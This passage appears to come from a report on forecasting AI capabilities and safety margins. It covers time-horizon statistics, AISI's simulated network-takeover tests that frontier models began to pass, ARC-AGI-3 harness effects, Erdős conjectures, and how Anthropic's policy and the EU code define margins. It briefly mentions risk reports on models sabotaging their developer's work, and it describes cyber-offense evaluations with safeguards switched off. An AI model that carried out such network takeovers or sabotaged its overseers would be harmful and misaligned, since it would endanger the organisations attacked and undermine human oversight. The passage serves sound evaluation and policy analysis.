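Averaging over tasks also makes the curve shallower than the curve for any single task. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore came mostly from averaging tasks it could do with tasks it could not.

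If an agent's log-odds of success on three tasks of equal length are −4, 0 and 4, its success rates are 1.8%, 50% and 98.2%, which average 50%. If a better agent's log-odds are one unit higher on every task, its odds on each are 2.7 times as high, and its success rates are 4.7%, 73.1% and 99.3%, which average 59%. The odds computed from the average success rate are only 1.4 times as high, because the easy task had almost no room to improve and the better agent still almost always fails the hard one.

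In this example, when the average odds grow 1.5-fold, the odds on each task grow about threefold. Six months would multiply the odds on one dangerous task by 2.8 at the slow pace and 9.9 at the fast one. Showing that the success rate on that task stays below 1% would take about 840 to 2,900 failed runs, instead of 435 to 684. The three log-odds are invented to resemble the GPT-5 record, so these numbers only roughly indicate the size of the error. The direction of the error is more certain, because any spread in difficulty among tasks of equal length flattens the average curve.

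Liu and colleagues give each task its own slope:

log(p/(1−p)) = a·(θ − b),

where θ is the model's ability, b the task's difficulty and a the slope. In their fit, one unit of difficulty corresponds to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. A doubling of the horizon therefore adds 0.85a to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 if a is 0.5, by 2.3 if a is 1 and by 5.5 if a is 2. They found steeper curves on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on a set of machine-learning competitions and a set of office tasks, so a developer cannot simply borrow a slope from another field.

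A task's a and b can be estimated only if some models pass it. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that none of their models solved, because the estimated difficulties would have been unreliable. A dangerous task that no model has passed would be left out for the same reason, and any slope a developer assumed for it would come from tasks that models can already do.

### A flat stretch in the scale

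METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced this straight-line relation with a flexible curve, the same for all models, that only has to rise with length. The fitted curve was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

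A developer in that period might have had a model that could do 3-minute tasks and worried about a particular 30-minute task. The margin would have been tenfold in task length but almost zero in difficulty, so a small improvement in the model could have eliminated it.

For today's strongest models, the correction changes little because the fitted curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates did better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures of predictive accuracy, computed on held-out groups of tasks, but much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The danger is that tasks longer than about 30 hours may not continue the line. There may be another flat stretch among them, or a steep one, and nobody can tell from shorter tasks.

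They also found that repeated runs are less informative than they look. When an agent tried the same task several times, all the results agreed in 83% of cases, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. A tester who collects 684 failures on one task can still bound the agent's success rate on that task if each run is a fresh attempt. Those failures are much weaker evidence about a different task of the same length, which the agent may always pass.

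One of Nguyen and Fithian's results could make the conversion unnecessary. Their statistical model gives each AI model an ability score on the log-odds scale, without reference to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may in practice have been tracking ability more than task length. Ability is the quantity a margin needs, because a rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every task, at least if all tasks share one slope. Nguyen and Fithian's model assumes this, but Liu and colleagues' model does not.

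### When the pace changes

All the growth factors so far extrapolate from past rates. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to review the company's internal data, and reported on the review in November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty.

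If the 89-day doubling time shortened by the same factor, horizons would double 3.9 times in six months. Even if the odds grew only 1.5-fold per doubling, they would grow 4.9-fold in total, and the tester would need about 1,450 failed runs. The ends of the interval give about 1,040 and 3,060 runs. A developer who had planned 684 runs based on the earlier trend would have done less than half of the 1,450 needed.

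That condition is quite uncertain. METR warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Still, a developer can hardly justify a margin that assumes no acceleration when an outside reviewer with access to internal data has just reported it.

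Forecasters have already been too slow on this measure. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, reaching 167 hours takes 3.8 more doublings. That would happen by early 2028 at 196 days per doubling, or by about May 2027 at four months per doubling, and both dates are before the forecast range begins. The slower pace gives a date inside the range only if the true horizon was near the bottom of its interval, at 5 hours.

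The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR's chart nearly reached that level on 8 May, with almost eight months of the year left, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would already be above the median.) If horizons kept doubling every four months, the best model would end the year with an 80% horizon nearly four times the panel's median, and its odds of success would be about 2.2 times the odds that a margin based on that median allowed for.

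## Three tests that models began to pass in 2026

In 2026 models began to pass some tests that every earlier model had failed or nearly failed. For three of these tests, the public record is good enough to work out what a careful forecaster could have predicted one model earlier.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models, often before their release. In one of its tests, "The Last Ones", an agent has to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview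 finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The table shows the attempts in which AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. For models that never finished, the range is the upper bound after n failures. For the others, it is an exact 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Attempts | Finished | Range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each | 0 | up to 45% |
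| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 10 each | 0 | up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |

AISI ran some older models more times at a smaller budget. Opus 4.5 failed all 15 attempts at 10 million tokens, which gives an upper bound of 18% on its success rate at that budget. This is tighter than the 45% bound from five long attempts, but it applies to an attacker with a smaller token budget. AISI found that models kept making progress as the budget grew, and it expects further progress beyond 100 million tokens.

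Based on the ten failures of Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 95% prediction interval of 0 to 3 successes in the next ten attempts. The April result is at the edge of that interval. The May result is far outside it, since under the rule the chance of six or more successes is 0.4%.

The interval assumed that the next model would be no better than Opus 4.6. The April result alone was not enough to reject that assumption. If the two models had been equally good, the chance that all three successes would come from the second was about one in ten. For six successes, that chance is one in 185.

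The number of steps completed was a better sign that a first success was near than the lack of full completions. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. If every step were equally hard and the agent stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 would mean it passed each step 95% of the time and had a 22% chance of completing all 32. A forecaster who made this calculation would have expected a first success soon.

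This calculation is crude, though. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, or about 220 over ten attempts, and the three attempts that finished account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the rise in the average came from the three that finished. An average of 16 steps means that an agent gets about halfway, but we can't tell from it how many hard steps are left.

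Human working time would have been a worse guide. METR's central estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 12 hours. The success curves used earlier would then give a success rate of roughly 40% on a 20-hour task, and an agent with that rate fails ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. The horizon estimate was very uncertain, and AISI warns that human time is an inexact predictor because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

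AISI's other simulation at the time, "Cooling Tower", concerns the computer systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. In May the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Both gains came from a later version of the same model, which is a problem for a developer who reassesses only at each new release.

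### AISI's doubling times and a harder simulation

AISI also estimates time horizons for shorter cyber tasks, at 80% success and with only 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

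AISI gave only one range around its 4.7-month estimate, 4.1 to 5.0 months, which it found by leaving out one model at a time. Like a bootstrap interval, this range does not account for how far the next model may land from the curve. AISI did say that its curve was not a prediction.

The tasks were too easy to measure how far the two models exceeded the trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time and the sixth whenever AISI lifted the token limit.

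AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

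Eleven successes in eleven runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also made eleven attempts, its upper bound would be 24%, and the odds of success would have grown at least tenfold from one OpenAI generation to the next. The largest margin in the earlier table, which allowed for six months of progress, was 4.2-fold.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the runs started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. Still, AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

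The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, models solved the simulation the first time AISI used it, so there were no earlier scores of zero on this test on which to base a forecast. AISI also said it had no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow down.

### ARC-AGI-3, where the score is not a success rate

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short, unfamiliar video games for AI agents, who must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two completed. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release in March, 0.50%.

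The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. For each level it finishes, it earns

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the number that a typical successful person needed. An unfinished level earns nothing. The score for a game is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A cap keeps it from exceeding the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The final score is the average over all the games, 55 of them in the set used to compare commercial models.

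If an agent finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as people, it would score 25%, although its success rate would be 100%. An agent that finished half the games in as many actions as people, and no levels of the others, would score 50%.

Scores near zero are even harder to interpret. In a game with five levels, the first level carries one fifteenth of the weight. A score of 0.50% could come from an agent that finishes only the first level of every game, using 3.7 times as many actions as a person, or from one that finishes only the first level, at human speed, in 7.5% of games. First levels are deliberately easy, and an agent pressing buttons at random occasionally gets through one. So the 0.50% was weak evidence of how close a model was to finishing a whole game.

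TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize verified 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and its September post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. All three scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects the model to the games), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

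| Model | Score | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.47 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | −0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 0.52 |

The best score rose by 4.45 on the log-odds scale from March to July and by another 1.36 by September. If the scores were success rates, the odds of success would have grown 86-fold and then another 3.9-fold. Part of the early rise comes from the way the score squares efficiency in actions. Near zero, an agent that halves its number of actions quadruples its score and gains 1.4 in log-odds, even if it finishes no more levels.

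At the top of the scale, the score is more like a success rate. ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. It had expected AI agents to need many more actions than people, even on games they could finish.

The paper lists four models at release, with scores of 0.50%, 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. In March, a forecaster who assumed no trend and used the scatter of those four scores on the log-odds scale would have calculated a 95% prediction interval of 0.02% to 3.3% for the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice the upper limit, and Opus 5 scored about nine times that limit.

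By late July, a forecaster could have drawn a straight line through the log-odds of the two record scores, 0.50% and 30.16%. For a model released six weeks later, that line gives a score of about two thirds, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The agreement is partly luck, and a line fits any two points exactly, so there is no scatter from which to calculate a prediction interval.

### How the harness changed the score

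GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum reasoning effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own method of preserving a model's reasoning between turns. This multiplied the odds by 42, an increase of 3.7 on the log-odds scale. Six months of new models had raised the best score by 5.8 on the same scale. With the OpenAI harness and reasoning set to "none", the model still scored 96.7%.

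TNW criticises a comparison that spread widely after the launch, including in its own coverage, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the OpenAI harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Based on those scores, the odds grew about 12,000-fold. With both models on the standard harness, they grew 20-fold.

OpenAI had already found the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained between turns and long histories were compressed.

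In the March paper, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without special software and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The leaderboard listed 0.0% for both games, although the model needed only better software to do well on the first.

ARC Prize left such harnesses out of its official scores because it wants to measure how a model handles something new, and the harnesses worked on the games their builders had studied but often failed on others. A developer making an inability argument, however, has to consider that an attacker can build software for the one task that matters.

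### The Erdős problems and the price of a first success

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a benchmark of 68 conjectures from the hundreds of unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. They are among the hardest and most interesting of those problems, and all were open in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs mechanically. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

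GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. After GPT-5.6 Sol's 68 failures, the upper bound on the average success rate was 4.3%, and the 95% prediction interval for another 68 attempts was 0 to 4 successes. This was the only one of the three tests on which the simplest interval contained the later result.

A forecaster who pooled the four older models would have set the upper bound too low. Their 272 failures give a bound of 1.1%, below GPT-6 Astra's 2.9%. Pooling narrows the interval by assuming that the new model is like the old ones. Even the bound from 68 attempts assumes that the outcomes are independent, but seven of the problems concern the same kind of number set. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that a single insight could conceivably solve all seven.

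The two successes depended on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software calculated its costs at the lower rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, and attempts that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by discarding any solution that cost more than $300 at the true prices. They also made many more attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Readers can use the reported costs to work out what the score would have been at several levels of effort.

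| Effort by GPT-6 Astra | Conjectures solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| One attempt each, stopped at $200 | 0 |
| One attempt each, stopped at $300 (the official rule) | 2 |
| One attempt each, stopped at about $550 | 3 |
| All attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 |

The solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247. With a limit of $200, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero, as the other four models did, if it had worked the same way under the lower limit. That is uncertain because a model has access to its remaining budget and can adjust its spending.

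Spending eleven times as much as the official run raised the odds of solving a conjecture 2.6-fold. Some of the gain came from trying again. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all 6 attempts and another in all 4, but it solved a third, Erdős's oldest open problem, which dates from 1931, in 2 of 4 attempts, and two more in only 1 of 3 attempts each. If a model's true success rate on a conjecture is one in three, three attempts in a row will all fail about 30% of the time.

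All 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. That puts the average success rate below about 1.7%, but a single conjecture with three failed attempts could still have a success rate of up to 63%. The results resemble those on METR's tasks, where repeated runs usually have the same outcome.

A model may also fail because of the format a test requires. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a proof that an OpenAI model found for an earlier Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model that found a correct argument but ran out of money while translating it into Lean would still score zero.

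### Choosing tests because models passed them

This section covers these three tests because models began to pass them, so they are a poor sample for judging forecasts. Suppose a forecaster issues perfectly calibrated 95% intervals for 100 tests on which all models score zero. About five results will still fall outside their intervals, and anyone who looks at only those five will conclude that the forecaster is always wrong.

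Test builders also select tasks that earlier models have not solved. AISI built Zero Energy after a model had finished its earlier simulation. Bloom picked his conjectures from those still open in August 2026, which excluded any that an earlier model had solved. He estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then. Older models therefore scored zero partly because of how he made the list, and the first model to do better was bound to look like a sudden improvement.

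Selective examples can also make progress look more orderly than it is. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models' cyber results follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. Its example is Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was fairly close. But their forecast for Cybench was much too low, and AISI's cyber trends failed twice within months.

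Models still scored zero on some tests, including the 78 certified-unsolved candidates from Terminal-Bench and METR's exercise in designing new evaluations. No AI system is known to have settled most of the Erdős conjectures.

The Erdős list is the best guide to how often scores of zero end, because its builders chose its 68 conjectures in advance, for their difficulty, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records every solution, whoever found it. By 29 October, after about two months, 17 of the conjectures had been solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October.

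That rate comes from a field in which a computer can check every answer, and OpenAI has not shown how many attempts its solutions took. Most dangerous tasks are slower and more expensive to test than a proof, so a developer can't assume the same rate applies to them. But a safety case also lists its dangerous tasks in advance, so this kind of count is more relevant to it than a collection of striking first successes.

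## Safety margins in Anthropic's policy and the EU Code of Practice

Claude Opus 4.6 failed AISI's 32-step network attack ten times, but Claude Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026. A developer that cites such failures as evidence of safety needs a rule for how far below the danger threshold a model must be and how soon to test it again. Anthropic once set such a rule using numbers, then withdrew the most important number and published its reasons. The European Union expects every company that signs its code of practice for the most advanced models to set a safety margin, but lets each company choose the size.

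### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for when the company must add safeguards or stop training. The first version (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own precautions. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it had a 50% success rate on tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic committed to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the precautions were ready.

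The margin was expressed in effective compute, the amount of compute that older training methods would have needed to match a model's performance. Unlike raw training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train the model, effective compute accounts for improvements in training methods. If a company doubles its compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. To measure it, Anthropic planned to track how model performance, such as prediction error on a test text, improved with scale.

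Anthropic promised to run its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

The worst case for this scheme is a model that only just avoids the warning. The next test comes when effective compute is four times as high, and the danger line is at six times. If a training run at constant speed reaches four times on day 40, it reaches six times on day 60, so the company has 20 days to finish testing and react.

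Anthropic also set a figure for elicitation, counting a model as ASL-3 if it could gain the dangerous ability through further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. The policy therefore had figures for growth and elicitation, two of the three terms in the sum set out at the start. Its main evaluation protocol had no figure for the third, the number of failed runs and the confidence they give. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the likelihood of reaching the next level, but only to inform its executives and board.

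A safety margin expressed as a multiple of compute is hard to interpret without knowing how success on the dangerous task grows with compute. The curve that Hu and colleagues fitted to small models can illustrate the range, although they used the number of parameters rather than effective compute. Suppose that −ln p, where p is the success rate, falls by 40% with each tenfold increase in effective compute. A sixfold increase then raises a success rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, and a rate of 10% to 21%. If −ln p falls by 60% instead, the rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to 3.4%. The same sixfold buffer can therefore correspond to a doubling of the success rate or to a rise of more than thirtyfold.

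### Why Anthropic withdrew the number

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect in October 2024. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule, and it lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the buffer because evaluation methods were still too immature for anyone to say with confidence how large it should be.

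On its policy updates page, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short in the first year. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The most recent tests had finished three days late, and Anthropic said the delay had improved their quality as part of its case for the longer interval.

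Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. AISI's cyber trends have since failed twice within months, which suggests that such predictions may now be necessary.

Anthropic had a good reason to withdraw the number, since a buffer that nobody can measure gives false reassurance. But the number was useful because it let Anthropic notice and admit that one set of tests did not establish a "6x" buffer. It is much harder to find out that a model was not "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

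### What the later versions require

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had reached version 2.2, which required a full assessment when a model had gained a factor of four in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or when six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect.

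To pass, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Widely accessible enhancements are techniques that a moderately well-funded group could use. Anthropic used the word "surprising" where a forecaster would give a probability. It also had to make informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks at the next round of tests. It hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough for judgements about risk, which implies that in 2025 it thought they were not. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

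Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and has amended it several times since. The table compares three versions.

| Version | When a new assessment is due | Size of the margin | Forecast | If the developer cannot show safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or 3 months | Sixfold effective compute | Internal, before each training run | Pause until the next level's precautions are ready |
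| 2.2, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or 6 months of elicitation gains | "Sufficiently" far below the threshold | Informal, up to the next assessment | Act as though the model has passed the threshold |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | None stated | None required | Explain why the benefits justify the risk; delay in certain cases |

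In the current version of its policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that at each threshold a developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it does not commit to meeting that standard if its competitors don't. It promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and Anthropic's fall short of theirs.

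The loss of the compute trigger matters most when progress speeds up. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the slower rate but ninefold at the faster one, which exceeds the entire old buffer. At the faster rate, the fourfold trigger would have required a new test after 3.8 months. METR's review put Anthropic's recent speed-up at 1.9 times, but based this on an index of benchmark results, not on effective compute.

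The extra analysis for a significantly more capable model could serve the same purpose as the trigger, but Anthropic decides which models qualify and gives no numerical threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and the rule for doubtful cases

The rule that had the most effect in practice contained no number. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. For this reason, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, eight days after that version took effect. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in its earlier models and concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had the ability.

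Anthropic had foreseen such a situation in a footnote. It wrote that there might be a long period in which models were "not demonstrably close to the Capability Threshold" but the company could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

The protections include classifiers (programs that check what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which customers get exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the defences, and stronger security against theft of the model. The security standard covers criminal groups and corporate spies, but not governments that target Anthropic specifically. Version 2.2 of the policy had also just excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a flaw in the safeguards than from theft.

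Anthropic applied the rule less plainly to AI research. Its policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic could show that a model was below this threshold by showing that it failed at a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. These tasks were easier than the researcher's work, and that difference was the safety margin. The margin disappeared as models improved. On METR's newer tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, near the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range.

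In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, but did not declare that it was acting as though the model had crossed the threshold. Such a report covers much of what the policy would have required for a model that had. Two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy replaced the rule.

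Anthropic's current policy keeps part of the safety margin idea by building an allowance for uncertainty into one of its thresholds. The threshold covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, and it applies as soon as it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. A developer that reaches it has to make a safety argument, which may at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do.

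### Claude Opus 5.5 and a threshold without a success rate

Since 2026 Anthropic has had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known types of weapon and people with basic training. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new types that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2.

The definition limits what evidence can support such a conclusion. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to get all the way from designing an agent to releasing it. It compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, where the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

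No tester can run that task even once, so there are no failed runs from which to calculate a bound on the success rate. Testers can examine parts of the work and compare the model with specialists, but someone then has to judge whether those results show that the model could do the whole task. Multiplying success rates for the parts, as Phuong and colleagues did for "Implement paper", would not solve the problem, since one missing skill could again cause every failure.

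The threshold has also changed. In 2025 the nearest equivalent was a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, for example by substantially accelerating existing processes. A model that only speeds up such a programme would have met that description but might not meet the current one, which requires that the model can substitute for scarce specialists. Anthropic revised the definition again in May 2026, four months before the finding on Opus 5.5, to more closely match the threat it was concerned about. That may well be an improvement, but a developer can widen a margin by redefining the danger as well as by showing that the model is weaker, and a reader who sees only "not reached" cannot tell which has happened.

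### The EU's margin

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Its part on catastrophic risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

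A company that signs the Code of Practice must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and attackers getting around safeguards.

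This list includes the growth and elicitation terms from the sum in log-odds. Its mention of historical accuracy goes further than anything in the three versions of Anthropic's policy compared above, because it amounts to asking for the coverage of past assessments. However, a company that makes one assessment every six months would need more than 14 years to collect the 29 correct intervals in a row that show 90% coverage.

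For each risk with tiers, signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. According to the European Commission, these estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and companies may use surveys and pooled forecasts. This is close to requiring a prediction interval for a first success. But a signatory may give a time range without a probability, and then nobody could check whether its ranges were right as often as they should have been.

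The commitments set many deadlines but don't specify a margin size, a confidence level or a maximum success rate. Companies may express the estimated risk in words, such as "moderate". They must describe their margins in a report to the Commission's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to a reference model.

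Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act, while the code remains voluntary.

The Commission could therefore act fairly easily against a company that had assessed no risks. Showing that a margin was too small would be harder, because the Commission would first have to establish what size was appropriate. The chairs of the drafting group also worried about staffing for such work. In a July 2025 statement, they warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for watching the frontier of AI development and thinking about what it meant for the Office, and they asked for a forecasting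 unit.

### What a numerical tolerance would demand

If a regulator did set a maximum success rate, the number of runs needed would follow from the formula for a record with no successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives that number for four rates. The table adds a fifth rate and the cost, assuming $300 per run, the limit Epoch AI set for one attempt at an Erdős conjecture.

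| Success rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Runs needed, all failed | Cost at $300 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $90,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $0.9 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $9 million |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | $90 million |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | $900 million |

If the odds of success could triple before the next assessment, each figure roughly triples too.

A large developer could manage the first few rows for one task. The later rows matter because a tolerance set for a whole deployment implies a much stricter one for each attempt. Clymer and colleagues gave the example of a 0.1% tolerance for the whole deployment window. If people make a thousand serious attempts in that time, and every success would be a catastrophe, each attempt can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success, which is the last row.

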